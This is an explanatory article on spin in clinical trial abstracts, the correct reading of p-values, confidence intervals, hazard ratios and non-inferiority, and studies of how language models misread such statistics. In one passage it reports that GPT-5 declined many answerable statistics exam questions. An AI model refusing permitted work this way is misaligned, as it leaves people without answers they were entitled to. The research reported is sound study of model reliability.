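# Can language models read statistical results correctly when the surrounding prose says otherwise?

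## What the numbers in a trial report say and how prose can depart from them

People increasingly use AI language models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini to search, summarise and combine published medical research, much of which consists of clinical trial reports. These reports present their findings both as numbers and as sentences that interpret the numbers, and the sentences often claim more than the numbers support. A doctor who relies on the sentences can get the wrong idea of a treatment, and so can a language model, which may then pass that idea on to many readers. To judge whether a model has read a trial correctly, we need to know the correct reading, and for most trials that takes only a few statistical ideas.

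### The primary endpoint and the figures attached to it

A randomized trial assigns people to treatments by chance so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the treatment. Chance also produces differences, so when a trial tracks many outcomes, a few will probably look impressive for that reason alone. Investigators guard against this by naming in advance one outcome, the primary endpoint, by which to judge the trial.

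A breast cancer trial published by Osborne and colleagues in 2002 compared fulvestrant, a monthly injection, with anastrozole, a daily pill, in 400 postmenopausal women whose advanced cancer had progressed on earlier hormone treatment. The primary endpoint was time to progression, roughly how long patients went before the cancer worsened. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, reprint the trial's abstract with the drugs masked as "treatment A" (fulvestrant) and "comparator B" (anastrozole). The hazard ratio for time to progression was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 1.14 and P = .43.

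The hazard ratio is the rate at which an event occurs in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. The ratio of 0.92 means the women on fulvestrant progressed at a rate 8% lower than the women on anastrozole.

That 8% is only the best single estimate from 400 women. A confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, and the method used to calculate it produces intervals that contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. Here the interval runs from a 26% lower rate with fulvestrant to a 14% higher rate, so the data are compatible with either a modest benefit or a small disadvantage.

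The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no true difference and the statistical model held. If the two drugs worked equally well, 43% of trials like this one would show a gap at least this large in either direction, so the observed gap is unremarkable. Because the calculation assumes that the drugs are equal, 43% is not the probability that they are. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

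### Recovering the p-value from the interval

These figures are not independent pieces of evidence, and anyone with a calculator can check one against another. Ratios behave symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, where halving and doubling lie equally far from "no difference", so the arithmetic uses natural logarithms. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, the standard error being the typical size of the chance error in it. The width of the interval therefore gives the standard error:

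$$SE = \frac{\ln 1.14 - \ln 0.74}{2 \times 1.96} = \frac{0.131 + 0.301}{3.92} \approx 0.11$$

Dividing the logarithm of the hazard ratio by this figure shows how many standard errors separate the result from "no difference":

$$z = \frac{\ln 0.92}{0.11} \approx \frac{-0.083}{0.11} \approx -0.76$$

A normal distribution puts about 45% of its area further out than 0.76 standard errors, counting both tails. So the recalculated p-value is about 0.45, against a published .43. Rounding explains most of the gap. Any hazard ratio between 0.915 and 0.925 appears in print as 0.92, and across that span the p-value runs from 0.42 to 0.48; a ratio of 0.917 would give exactly .43. (Osborne's original abstract also specifies a 95.14% interval, which the reprint gives as 95%. The correction moves p by less than 0.01.)

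A standard error of 0.11 also implies that the trial recorded about 330 progressions, because the standard error for two groups of similar size is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of events. Halving the width of the interval would have taken four times as many progressions.

The median times to progression in the abstract could also easily mislead. They were 5.4 months with fulvestrant and 3.4 months with anastrozole, a difference of two months, or nearly 60%. A median marks only the time by which half the group had progressed, while the hazard ratio draws on the whole follow-up. If progression rates had been constant over time, a hazard ratio of 0.92 would turn a median of 3.4 months into about 3.7. A reader who relies on the two-month gap is using the summary most favorable to fulvestrant, although the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (P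 = .43).

### "No difference was shown" and "there is no difference"

Osborne and colleagues wrote that fulvestrant "was as effective as" anastrozole. For an experiment described further on, researchers rewrote the abstract to remove the favourable slant, and their version reads "was not more effective than". Both phrases sit next to the same hazard ratio, interval and p-value. The rest of the abstract changed more than one might expect:

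| Item | Published version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Time to progression, in words | "as effective as" | "not more effective than" |
| Time to progression, in numbers | 0.92 (0.74 to 1.14), P = .43 | the same |
| Time to treatment failure | absent | 0.96 (0.77 to 1.19), P = .69 |
| Deaths | absent | 35.4% v 33.5% |
| Clinical benefit rate | 42.2% v 36.1%, P = .26 | absent |
| Median duration of response, responders only | 19.0 v 10.8 months | absent |
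| Duration of response, all patients | ratio 1.35 (1.10 to 1.67) | the same |
| Conclusion | "at least as effective as"; "an additional treatment option" | "not more effective than" |

The rewriting replaced two comparisons that looked good for fulvestrant with two that did not. Someone who rates the published version more favourably could be responding to the wording, the choice of numbers, or both. Any experiment that uses pairs like this one measures the combined effect of wording and numbers.

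The primary result does not support the phrase "as effective as". The data would have to rule out a meaningful loss of effect, but the interval includes a rate of progression up to 14% higher. Trials designed to support such a claim set a non-inferiority margin in advance, which is the largest loss of effect that would still count as acceptable. The abstract does not mention a margin.

The neutral phrase "not more effective than" also has a problem. Taken literally, it asserts that fulvestrant has no advantage, but the interval reaches down to 0.74, which would be a sizeable advantage. It would be more accurate to say that the trial did not show a difference in time to progression, and that the rate of progression with fulvestrant could plausibly be anywhere from 26% lower to 14% higher. Trial authors rarely state this kind of uncertainty. *Reporting and interpretation of results from clinical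 trials* covers 94 reports containing 120 treatment comparisons. For 54.2% of the comparisons, the trial authors concluded flatly that the treatment had no benefit. They gave both confidence intervals and p-values in 84% of the reports, but referred to uncertainty when drawing their conclusions in only 3 of the 94.

A non-significant result can still be good evidence that a treatment has no benefit. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron (2023), in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, examined 169 such results using likelihood ratios, which compared how well the data were predicted by "no effect" and by the benefit that the investigators had planned to detect. The data favoured "no effect" by more than 10 to 1 in 69.2% of the results and by more than 100 to 1 in 52.1%. The p-values correlated only weakly with these ratios (0.16), so a large p-value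 alone does not show whether a trial found good evidence of no benefit or little evidence either way.

The answer also depends on the size of the benefit being compared with no effect. The Osborne figures favour no effect over a hazard ratio of 0.75 by about 4 to 1. They very slightly favour a ratio of 0.92 over no effect, as they must, because the trial observed 0.92.

More data can settle a question that one trial leaves open. *Fulvestrant is an effective and well-tolerated endocrine therapy for postmenopausal women*, a review of the drug's trials, includes a sister trial of the same two drugs with a hazard ratio of 0.98 (0.80 to 1.21). Weighting the two results by their precision gives a combined ratio of about 0.95, with an interval of about 0.82 to 1.10, and a published combined analysis concluded that fulvestrant was non-inferior. So Osborne's sentence may well have been true, but it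 was stronger than Osborne's own primary result could support, and a reader of that abstract could not have known whether it was true.

### Spin

Researchers who study medical writing use the term "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results support, whether or not anyone intends it. An author may be selling something, may be copying the phrasing of earlier papers, or may simply believe in the treatment.

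In *A new classification of spin in systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (2016), Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues collected 39 types of spin and sorted them into three groups. Their examples come from systematic reviews, which gather all studies on a question by a stated method and often pool the results statistically (a meta-analysis), but most of the types also occur in single trials.

- *Misleading reporting* leaves out or obscures something the reader needs. One review's abstract covered 36 trials without mentioning that only 8 of them contributed to the pooled result for the primary outcome.
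- *Inappropriate interpretation* draws a conclusion that the results, even when fully reported, do not support. Reviewers of albumin, a fluid given to seriously ill patients, called it "a safe treatment" although the relative risk of death was 1.11, with an interval of 0.95 to 1.28. They had read the lack of a significant difference as proof of safety, while the data allowed for 28% more deaths.
- *Inappropriate extrapolation* stretches a result beyond what the researchers studied. A review of biologic drugs for psoriasis as a class ended with a conclusion about the efficacy of one particular drug.

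"As effective as" in the Osborne abstract belongs with the albumin example. The missing figures on treatment failure and deaths look more like misleading reporting, and such selective omission seems common in abstracts. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) describes a sample of 43 wound care trials without a clear primary outcome. For 32 of them, the full text included at least one non-significant outcome, but the abstract did so for only 12.

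Yavchitz and colleagues also asked 122 people from Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews, which types of spin in an abstract were most likely to distort a reader's interpretation. Respondents ranked recommendations for practice unsupported by the findings first, misleading titles second and selective reporting third.

### How often it happens

The usually quoted figure, that about 60% of abstracts contain spin, comes from *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), by Isabelle Boutron and colleagues. They audited 72 trials published in December 2006 with a non-significant primary endpoint and found spin in the conclusions of 58.3% of the abstracts (95% interval 46.1% to 69.8%). Spin was less common in the full-text conclusions (50.0%), the abstracts' results sections (37.5%) and the titles (18.0%).

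Most later audits found similar rates. Chiu and colleagues collected five measurements from trials of this type, and the median share of abstracts with spin was 60.5% (range 40.0% to 68.1%). *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology* (Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues, 2025) found spin in 35 of 66 abstracts (53%). The most recent audit, *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026), also covered trials that succeeded. It found spin in 14 of the 22 reports with a non-significant primary endpoint (64%) and in 9 of the 46 with a significant one (20%). In one of the unsuccessful trials, the hazard ratio was 0.847 (P = .477). The investigators blamed immature data and imbalances between the groups, and still called the regimen an "important" option.

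Two audits of cardiology abstracts found very different rates of spin. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (Khan, Lateef and colleagues, 2019) found it in 57% of 93 abstracts from six leading journals, while *Evaluation of “Spin” in the Abstracts of Randomized Controlled Trial Reports* found it in 18 of 66, or 27.3%. The audits sampled different trials, but identifying spin also takes judgement. Two readers on Khan's team, using the same written criteria, reached a kappa of 0.73 for the conclusions of abstracts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Of the 41 abstract conclusions they graded as spun, 30 were in the mildest grade, where the authors had admitted the non-significant result or expressed some doubt, and 5 were in the most severe.

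About half of abstracts of trials that missed their primary endpoint seem to contain spin, though estimates vary widely. Industry funding does not obviously explain this. Khan and colleagues found no association between industry funding and spin. In the myeloma trials, spin was more common with nonprofit funding (8 of 12) than with industry or mixed funding (14 of 54), but after adjustment for other features of the trials, missing the primary endpoint was the only clear predictor.

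### What spin does to human readers

These departures would matter little if expert readers relied only on the numbers. In a randomized experiment published in 2014, Boutron and colleagues tested whether they do. Their result has since become the human baseline for tests of language models.

The registry record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Impact of "Spin" on the Interpretation of Results of Randomized Trials*, describes the design. The team chose 30 published abstracts of two-arm cancer trials that had at least 100 patients and a non-significant primary endpoint. Each abstract had spin in its conclusion. One researcher rewrote every abstract without the spin, following written rules and staying within 25 words of the original length, and a second researcher checked the result. This produced 30 pairs of spun and neutral abstracts, including a pair for the Osborne abstract. The team removed titles,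 authors, journals and trial names, and replaced treatment names with generic terms, so that readers could not rely on what they already knew.

The readers were 300 clinicians who had published cancer trials, were investigators on registered trials, or reviewed French national cancer grants. A computer randomly assigned each clinician one abstract, and five clinicians read each version of each abstract. They knew only that they were taking part in a survey on how people interpret abstracts. The main question was how likely treatment A was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). This rating is the benefit score. The spin effect is the mean benefit score for spun versions minus the mean for neutral versions.

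The spin effect was 0.71 points, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 1.35 and P = .030. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the mean ratings for all five questions (though it has the rewriting backwards, as if the team had added spin to neutral originals):

| Question (0 to 10) | Spun | Neutral | Difference | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to patients | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.71 | .03 |
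| Rigour of the methods | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 | .034 |
| Importance of the study | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 | .18 |
| Interest in reading the full article | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.77 | .029 |
| Interest in another trial | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.64 | .061 |

Spin only partly misled the clinicians. Their average benefit score for the spun versions stayed well below the middle of the scale. They also rated those versions as less rigorous, although both versions described the same trials, which suggests that some of them noticed a problem with the reporting. Spin still raised the benefit score, so readers, at least as a group, can apparently trust a paper less while rating its treatment more highly.

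The size of the effect deserves some caution, because so much later work leans on it. The check that worked for Osborne works here too, and without logarithms, since the result is a difference and not a ratio. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.33, and 0.71 is 2.17 times that, which reproduces the published P = .030. But the interval stretches from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate. The team had planned the experiment around a difference of a full point and found a smaller one. So 0.71 is a rough benchmark, and a language model with a spin effect of 1.2, say, would still fall within what the data allow for human experts. (Yun and colleagues gave the same 30 pairs to 22 language models and found larger effects on average.)

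Spin seems to shift patients' ratings more than those of cancer specialists. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, recruited 900 patients and caregivers from a large online community and showed each of them one news story about a drug, either as published or with the spin removed. The question and scale were nearly the same as in the experiment with specialists. Spin raised the mean rating by 1.7 points for stories about preclinical research, by 1.8 for early trials without randomization, and by 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2), from 4.9 to 7.2, for late-stage randomized trials. Lay readers may be easier to sway, but news stories also allow cruder spin than journal abstracts and seldom print a confidence interval that a sceptical reader could check. The two experiments differ in both readers and texts, so they cannot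 separate these explanations.

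## How models read p-values and confidence intervals in neutral text

A model that rates a drug too highly after reading a spun abstract may have followed the slanted wording, or it may read statistics badly regardless of the wording. Tests on neutral text help separate these explanations. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) ran the most direct test in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*. They checked whether models, as researchers often do, mistakenly treat results just below and just above p = 0.05 as different in kind, so that 0.049 shows an effect and 0.051 shows none. Critics call this dichotomania, though a plainer name is threshold reading.

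It is a mistake because the p-value is a continuous, noisy measure of evidence. Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025) gives McShane's example of a study with p = 0.005 and a replication with p = 0.19. The results lie 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from "no difference". Two equally precise studies of the same effect would differ by at least that much about 29% of the time, so the results are less contradictory than they look.

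### The experiment with 0.049 and 0.051

McShane and his coauthors tested 12 models in August and September 2024: five versions of ChatGPT (3.5 Turbo, 4, 4 Turbo, 4o and 4o Mini), three of Gemini (1.0 Pro, 1.5 Flash and 1.5 Pro) and four of Claude (3 Haiku, 3 Sonnet, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet). Each model read a short summary of an invented study and answered a multiple-choice question with only a letter. The researchers varied only the p-value and ran every combination 100 times. The most important comparisons are 0.049 against 0.051, and 0.099 against 0.101, since some fields use 0.10 as a looser cut-off. They asked three questions that earlier studies had put to academic researchers.

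The *description* question is about terminal cancer patients who wrote every day, either about their own blessings (group A) or about other people's misfortunes (group B). Group A lived 8.2 months on average after diagnosis and group B 7.5. The model has to choose the most accurate summary: group A lived longer, less long, no different, or "it cannot be determined". The correct answer is that group A lived longer, because the p-value only bears on whether the difference would hold for other patients. In one version of the question, every option opens with "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study", which should make it clear that the question is only about these patients.

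In the *prediction* question, 52% of patients in a trial recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B. The model must say whether a new patient from the same population is more likely to recover on A than on B, with the same kinds of options. In the *decision* question, the model is given the same trial and must recommend A, recommend B, or advise that there is no difference between them.

McShane and colleagues count option A as correct every time. Averaging their published counts over the 12 models gives the following percentages of correct answers:

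| Question | p = 0.049 | p = 0.051 | p = 0.099 | p = 0.101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description, with "Speaking only of…" | 100 | 95 | 89 | 89 |
| Description, without it | 100 | 83 | 66 | 57 |
| Prediction | 98 | 29 | 12 | 9 |
| Decision | 96 | 58 | 44 | 38 |

These averages hide abrupt changes, which individual models tended to show. On the prediction question, six models (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, both Gemini 1.5 models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) went from 100 correct answers at a p-value of 0.049 to one or none at 0.051. GPT-4o fell to 31. GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3 Sonnet were almost as accurate at 0.051 as at 0.049, but their accuracy dropped sharply before 0.099. The paper states that every ChatGPT model switched at 0.05 on this question, but its counts show that GPT-4o Mini did so only after the researchers added advice to the prompt.

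On the decision question, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3 Haiku recommended drug A at all four p-values, while both Gemini 1.5 models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet almost entirely stopped recommending it once p passed 0.05. Academic researchers had also done better on this question than on prediction.

When the description question lacked its opening phrase, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 100 correct answers to none as p moved from 0.049 to 0.051. With the phrase, it was right every time. So part of the trouble seems to be that models mistook a statement about the people in the study for one about people in general. But Claude 3 Opus still dropped from 100 correct answers to 41 even with the phrase.

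The researchers also tested o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025, to see whether thinking before answering would help. It fell from 100 to 0 on prediction and from 100 to 18 on decision. On description, even with the opening phrase, it was right 96 times at 0.051 but only 15 times at 0.101, fewer than any of the five ChatGPT models, including the oldest, which was right 23 times. McShane told Kellogg Insight his guess was that newer models imitate human writing more closely, including its mistakes.

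### Is "cannot be determined" a wrong answer?

The case for scoring option A as correct at every p-value is Bayesian. Suppose that before the trial every size of difference, in either direction, was equally plausible (a flat prior). After the trial, the plausible values of the true difference form a normal curve centred on the observed one. If the observed difference favours A and lies $z$ standard errors from zero, the share of that curve on A's side is

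$$P(\text{A is better}) = \Phi(z) = 1 - \frac{p}{2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $p$ is the two-sided p-value. That gives 97.55% at p = 0.049 and 97.45% at p = 0.051. Even at 0.26, the largest value that the researchers used on this question, A has an 87% chance of being the better drug.

A flat prior can overstate the chance that a new drug works, since many new drugs do nothing. Suppose instead that in half of all such comparisons the two drugs work exactly equally well. A result at p = 0.05 favours the best-fitting difference over no difference by at most 6.8 to 1, which leaves at least a 13% chance that the drugs are equal. If the prior favoured neither drug, drug A would still be much more likely to be better than worse. Raising p from 0.049 to 0.051 would still hardly matter, since it lowers that ratio only from 6.9 to 6.7.

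Still, a careful statistician could reject option A on the prediction question, because it states as fact that patients are more likely to recover on drug A, and the trial leaves some chance that this is false. "It cannot be determined" is then a reasonable answer. Models nearly always gave it when they did not choose A, and very rarely said that patients were equally likely to recover on either drug. So the 29% in the table does not mean that models drew a false conclusion in the other 71% of cases.

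Caution alone cannot explain the pattern, because the same models chose A 100 times out of 100 at 0.049. But a forced choice between letters makes a continuous judgement look like an abrupt change. A reader who asserts things only when at least 97.5% sure would answer this question exactly as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and 97.5% is no less reasonable a standard than 95% or 99%. The prediction result alone therefore shows that most of these models follow the conventional cut-off closely, but not whether they understand what a p-value is.

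Errors on the other two questions are harder to excuse, because nobody needs a standard of certainty to see that 8.2 is more than 7.5. When the opening phrase was missing, Claude 3 Sonnet answered that the two groups' survival was "no different" in 1,566 of 3,000 runs across all ten p-values and all three prompt versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 770 times and GPT-4 Turbo 588 times. On the decision question, when the models didn't choose drug A, they usually advised that there is no difference, which mistakes a lack of proof for proof of equality, much as the albumin reviewers did.

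Some answers do not follow any threshold. On the description question with the opening phrase, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 59 times at p = 0.099 and 100 times at p = 0.101. Claude 3 Opus was right 41 times at p = 0.051, 56 times at p = 0.099 and 72 times at p = 0.101.

The design also has weaknesses. Running one question a hundred times shows how consistently a model answers that question, and all the questions were based on only two invented studies. The correct option was also always A, the first on the list. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest and oldest of the Claude models, chose A every time at the p-values in the table. It may have read the results correctly, or it may have favoured the first option. Its behaviour under a slightly different prompt makes it less likely that it read the results correctly.

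### Quoting the statisticians' own warning

In 2016 the American Statistical Association published six principles to correct common misuse of p-values. The third warns against basing conclusions or decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, which is the mistake at issue. McShane and colleagues added either all six principles or only the third to each question and expected this to help.

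The principles made the prediction answers worse. At p = 0.051, the average share of correct answers fell from 29% to 5% with all six principles and to 12.5% with the third alone. Claude 3 Haiku's share fell from 100% to 0% with all six and to 17% with the third alone.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers suggest that the statisticians' advice did not simply make it more careful, although "cannot be determined" is a respectable answer. After reading all six principles, it chose drug A 100 times at p = 0.01 and never at p = 0.049, so the advice had moved its cut-off without removing it. After reading only the third principle, it never chose A, even at p = 0.01. McShane and colleagues suspect that any mention of thresholds and significance leads a model to give them more weight.

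Their general conclusion, that the principles do not help and arguably do harm, fits the 12 models of 2024 better than it fits o3-mini. With the third principle in the prompt, o3-mini's score on the description question (with the opening phrase) rose from 15 to 72 at p = 0.101, and its prediction score rose from 0 to 37 at p = 0.051. Its decision score hardly changed (19 against 18). A reasoning model may be better able to use such a warning, but one small model is weak evidence.

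### Knowing the definition and using it

When the researchers asked GPT-4o to explain an answer at p = 0.051, it replied that there was "not enough statistical evidence to reject the null hypothesis" at the conventional level. That statement is correct by textbook standards, but the error comes in drawing a conclusion about the drugs from it. A test that asks only for definitions will miss that error.

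Some tests come close to measuring only how models read statistical results in neutral text. In *Better ask ChatGPT?!*, Weise, Stenzhorn and Wagenpfeil (2025) gave Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and GPT-4 26 common statistical misinterpretations and asked whether each was true. With a prompt that explained the context of significance testing, the models rejected 97% of the statements, and 85% of their explanations were fully correct. With a bare true-or-false prompt, the figures were 73% and 54%.

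*Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests*, a 2026 comparison of six models tested through their ordinary chat interfaces, found a similar gap between verdicts and reasons. The models rejected most of the false statements. Some made no errors when given the statements one at a time, but the models did worse when given all 25 together. Even when a verdict was correct, the explanation often contained new fallacies, such as applying thresholds as a ritual or assuming that "no effect" needs no justification. These explanations matter as much as the verdicts because people who ask a model for statistical advice read both.

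Every statement in both tests was false, so a model that rejected everything would get full marks. In the test by Weise and colleagues, the smallest model's score rose from 65% to 100% with a better prompt. The prompt may have improved the model's understanding or just made it more likely to reject any statement. Only a test that also included true statements could distinguish between these explanations.

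McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave 15 models the 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams, ranging from high school to doctoral level. Scores ran from 55% for Gemini 2.0 to 78% for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 scored 77%, GPT-5.4 74% and Claude 4.6 69%. The models used much the same concepts in their explanations and differed mainly in how reliably they applied them.

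Those scores understate the models' ability. A third of the questions depend on an image, and up to seven more need a result from an earlier question that the models never saw. McGee and colleagues also counted a refusal to answer as an error. GPT-5 scored 67%, but it gave wrong answers to only 7 of the 73 questions, and most of its other errors were refusals. Grok 4.3 scored highest and never declined, but it got 16 wrong. Anyone using a model to read trials might well prefer GPT-5 because it gave fewer wrong answers.

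*CareMedEval dataset* (Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the work of reading a trial. It contains 534 questions from French medical exams in which students appraise a published research article, and 239 of the questions involve statistics. Most have several correct options, and an exact match requires choosing all the correct options and no others. GPT-4.1 did this on 49% of questions, or 53% when asked to reason first. Under the exam's marking, which gives partial credit, it scored 68% without reasoning and 71% with it; students need 70%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, also reached 71% at its high reasoning setting.

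Statistics questions were among the models' weaker categories, though the models were given only plain text, without the figures where many articles put their results. More worryingly, removing the article lowered their exact-match scores by only 5 to 15 points, so much of what they got right must have come from general medical knowledge or memory of well-known trials rather than from the article.

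Models can also make mistakes when they have to calculate the result themselves. Staudt (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Statistical Software?*, gave seven models survey data from 134 Swiss schoolchildren and asked whether riding a kick scooter was associated with knee pain, which 52% of riders and 30% of non-riders had. All seven chose the right test, a chi-square test, and stated the hypotheses correctly. But Llama 4 Scout, Apertus 8B, Phi 4 and Qwen 3.5 9B could not determine how many children were in the data. GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 built the right tables, interpreted the result well and reported p = 0.07.

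Staudt marks this last figure down because standard software gives 0.12. The software applies Yates' correction, an adjustment for small tables, and the models did not. That seems harsh, since 0.07 is correct for the uncorrected test and many statisticians consider the correction too conservative. The example does show how fragile it is to read a p-value against a threshold, since the result for the same 134 children falls above or below 0.10 depending on a software default.

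On well-defined tasks like this, current models can be very good. Seboe and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating the performance of ChatGPT‑5, Claude, and DeepSeek for statistical analysis*, found high accuracy and reproducibility, and deviations serious enough to affect a conclusion were rare. Performance is less certain when a model has to decide for itself what a p-value means for a question. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes a case, with no slanted text, in which an AI agent had to rate from 0 to 100 whether humans lose more teeth during life than other primates do. Its three comparisons had p-values of 0.078, 0.145 and 0.684, and in the first, chimpanzees lost more teeth than humans. The agent settled on 60, a mild yes. The paper explains that the agent mistook high p-values for strong evidence. The agent may instead have simply been too lenient, since it also noted that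 some comparisons lacked strong statistical support.

These newer tests show that the models of early 2026 know more statistics and calculate better than those of 2024. They do not show whether the jump at 0.05 has disappeared, because none of them moves a p-value across 0.05 while holding everything else constant.

### Confidence intervals

Researchers have tested confidence intervals less often than p-values, with mixed results. With the bare prompt, the three models tested by Weise and colleagues rejected 82% of the false statements about single p-values but only 60% of those about confidence intervals. The 60% figure comes from just 15 answers, five per model, so it is only suggestive. The 2026 comparison of six models also lists overconfident readings of intervals among the recurring fallacies in explanations.

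*LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) asked models to put confidence intervals around their own answers to rough estimation problems, and the intervals contained the true value far less often than the stated confidence level. Producing an interval is a separate skill from reading one, so a model could do badly on this task and still read a published interval correctly.

The best evidence on reading them comes from Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, who planted impossible statistics in otherwise plausible business and public health claims. In one, an analyst reports a customer retention rate of 75% with a 95% interval from 74.97% to 75.03%, based on 2,400 customers. The standard error of such a percentage is

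$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{2400}} \approx 0.0088$$

or 0.88 percentage points. A proper interval would therefore be about 3.5 points wide, and the reported one is 0.06, nearly 60 times too narrow.

Pradhan and Goley asked six models to review such claims one at a time. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 identified this exact flaw every time, and the open models Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think did so in 95% and 97% of cases. Opus 4.5 even estimated that the interval was 50 to 60 times too narrow. An impossible p-value was much harder. It came from a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times and counts how often chance alone does as well, so that with 1,000 shuffles p cannot fall much below 0.001. The claim reported a p-value below that kind of floor, and detection ranged from 0% to 23%. (All six models also criticised every valid claim, which is why the researchers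 counted only answers that named the specific flaw.)

These models can check an interval against a sample size when asked, but they mostly don't when the same claim appears among others. Pradhan and Goley put the claim in a workplace message thread where three other sources disagreed with the analyst, and asked for a single best estimate. In one run, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the interval looked suspiciously tight, but still gave the analyst's figure of 49% "significant weight" and settled on 52 to 55%, although the other sources centred on about 82%. Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in only 15% of its reasoning traces, and in 65% of those it still endorsed the source. Across all three kinds of impossible statistic, its estimates moved 67% of the way from the other sources towards the analyst's figure, compared with 68% when the statistics were valid.

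## How models read hazard ratios and non-inferiority margins

A smaller p-value means stronger evidence against "no difference", whatever the trial measured. Hazard ratios and non-inferiority results need more context. The reader has to know whether the event is good or bad for patients, whether the figures are ratios or percentage points, and, in a non-inferiority trial, what the margin is. Reports often give the scale and the margin in the methods section, far from the result.

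### What a hazard ratio of 0.75 means

Suppose a trial reports a hazard ratio of 0.75 for a new drug compared with an old one. If the event is death, patients on the new drug died at a 25% lower rate. If the event is recovery, they recovered at a 25% lower rate, so the new drug did worse. A reader used to trials that count deaths can easily get the second case backwards. The order of the arms also matters, because dividing old by new gives 1.33 from the same data.

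A ratio of 0.75 for death does not mean that patients live 25% longer. How much longer they live depends on how the death rate changes over time. If it is proportional to $t^{k-1}$, where $t$ is the time since the trial began, the median survival times have the ratio

$$\frac{\text{median on new drug}}{\text{median on old drug}} = 0.75^{-1/k}$$

The same hazard ratio is compatible with different gains in median survival. The median rises by 33% if the death rate is constant (k = 1), by 15% if the rate grows in proportion to time (k = 2), and by 78% if the rate starts high and then falls (k = 0.5).

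Readers also mistake the relative effect for an absolute one, as if 25 more patients in every 100 would survive. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *How to interpret hazard ratios*, give the formula that converts one into the other when the hazard ratio stays constant over time:

$$S_{\text{new}}(t) = S_{\text{old}}(t)^{HR}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the share of patients still alive at time $t$. With a hazard ratio of 0.75, the result depends heavily on how many patients would have survived on the old drug:

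| Alive on old drug | Alive on new drug | Gain in percentage points | Relative fall in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.2% | 1.2 | 25% |
| 50% | 59.5% | 9.5 | 19% |
| 10% | 17.8% | 7.8 | 9% |

Reading a hazard ratio of 0.75 as "25% fewer deaths" is accurate only while deaths are rare. A reader also needs the survival rate on the old drug to work out the absolute benefit from the hazard ratio.

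Bartlett and colleagues also warn against telling a patient that the drug cuts their own risk by the published factor. In their invented example, half the population carries an undetected gene that raises the death rate fivefold, and the treatment halves the death rate for everyone. The hazard ratio for the whole trial starts at 0.50, but by their formulas it climbs to about 0.73 before it returns towards 0.50. Carriers die sooner without the treatment, so for a while the surviving controls include a smaller share of carriers than the surviving treated patients do. A reader could easily conclude from the rising ratio that the drug is wearing off, even though it still halves every patient's death rate.

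### The non-inferiority rule

Investigators run a non-inferiority trial when a new treatment has some other advantage, such as fewer side effects or a lower price, and they want to know whether it works nearly as well as the old one. The steps for reading the result are:

1. Establish which direction is worse for patients. If the event is harmful and the ratio is new over old, higher is worse.
2. Find the margin and its scale, and check that the investigators fixed it before they saw the results.
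3. Look at the end of the confidence interval on the worse side. If it stops short of the margin, the new treatment is non-inferior.
4. If the whole interval lies beyond the margin, the new treatment is inferior. If the margin falls inside the interval, the trial has not settled the question.
5. Compare the interval with "no difference" separately, to see whether either treatment is statistically better.

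For a harmful event and a margin of 1.25, five possible intervals for the hazard ratio give these verdicts:

| 95% interval | Compared with 1.25 | Compared with 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70–0.90 | wholly below | wholly below | non-inferior and also superior |
| 0.85–1.15 | wholly below | includes 1 | non-inferior |
| 0.95–1.35 | includes 1.25 | includes 1 | inconclusive |
| 1.05–1.20 | wholly below | wholly above | non-inferior but statistically worse |
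| 1.30–1.60 | wholly above | wholly above | inferior |

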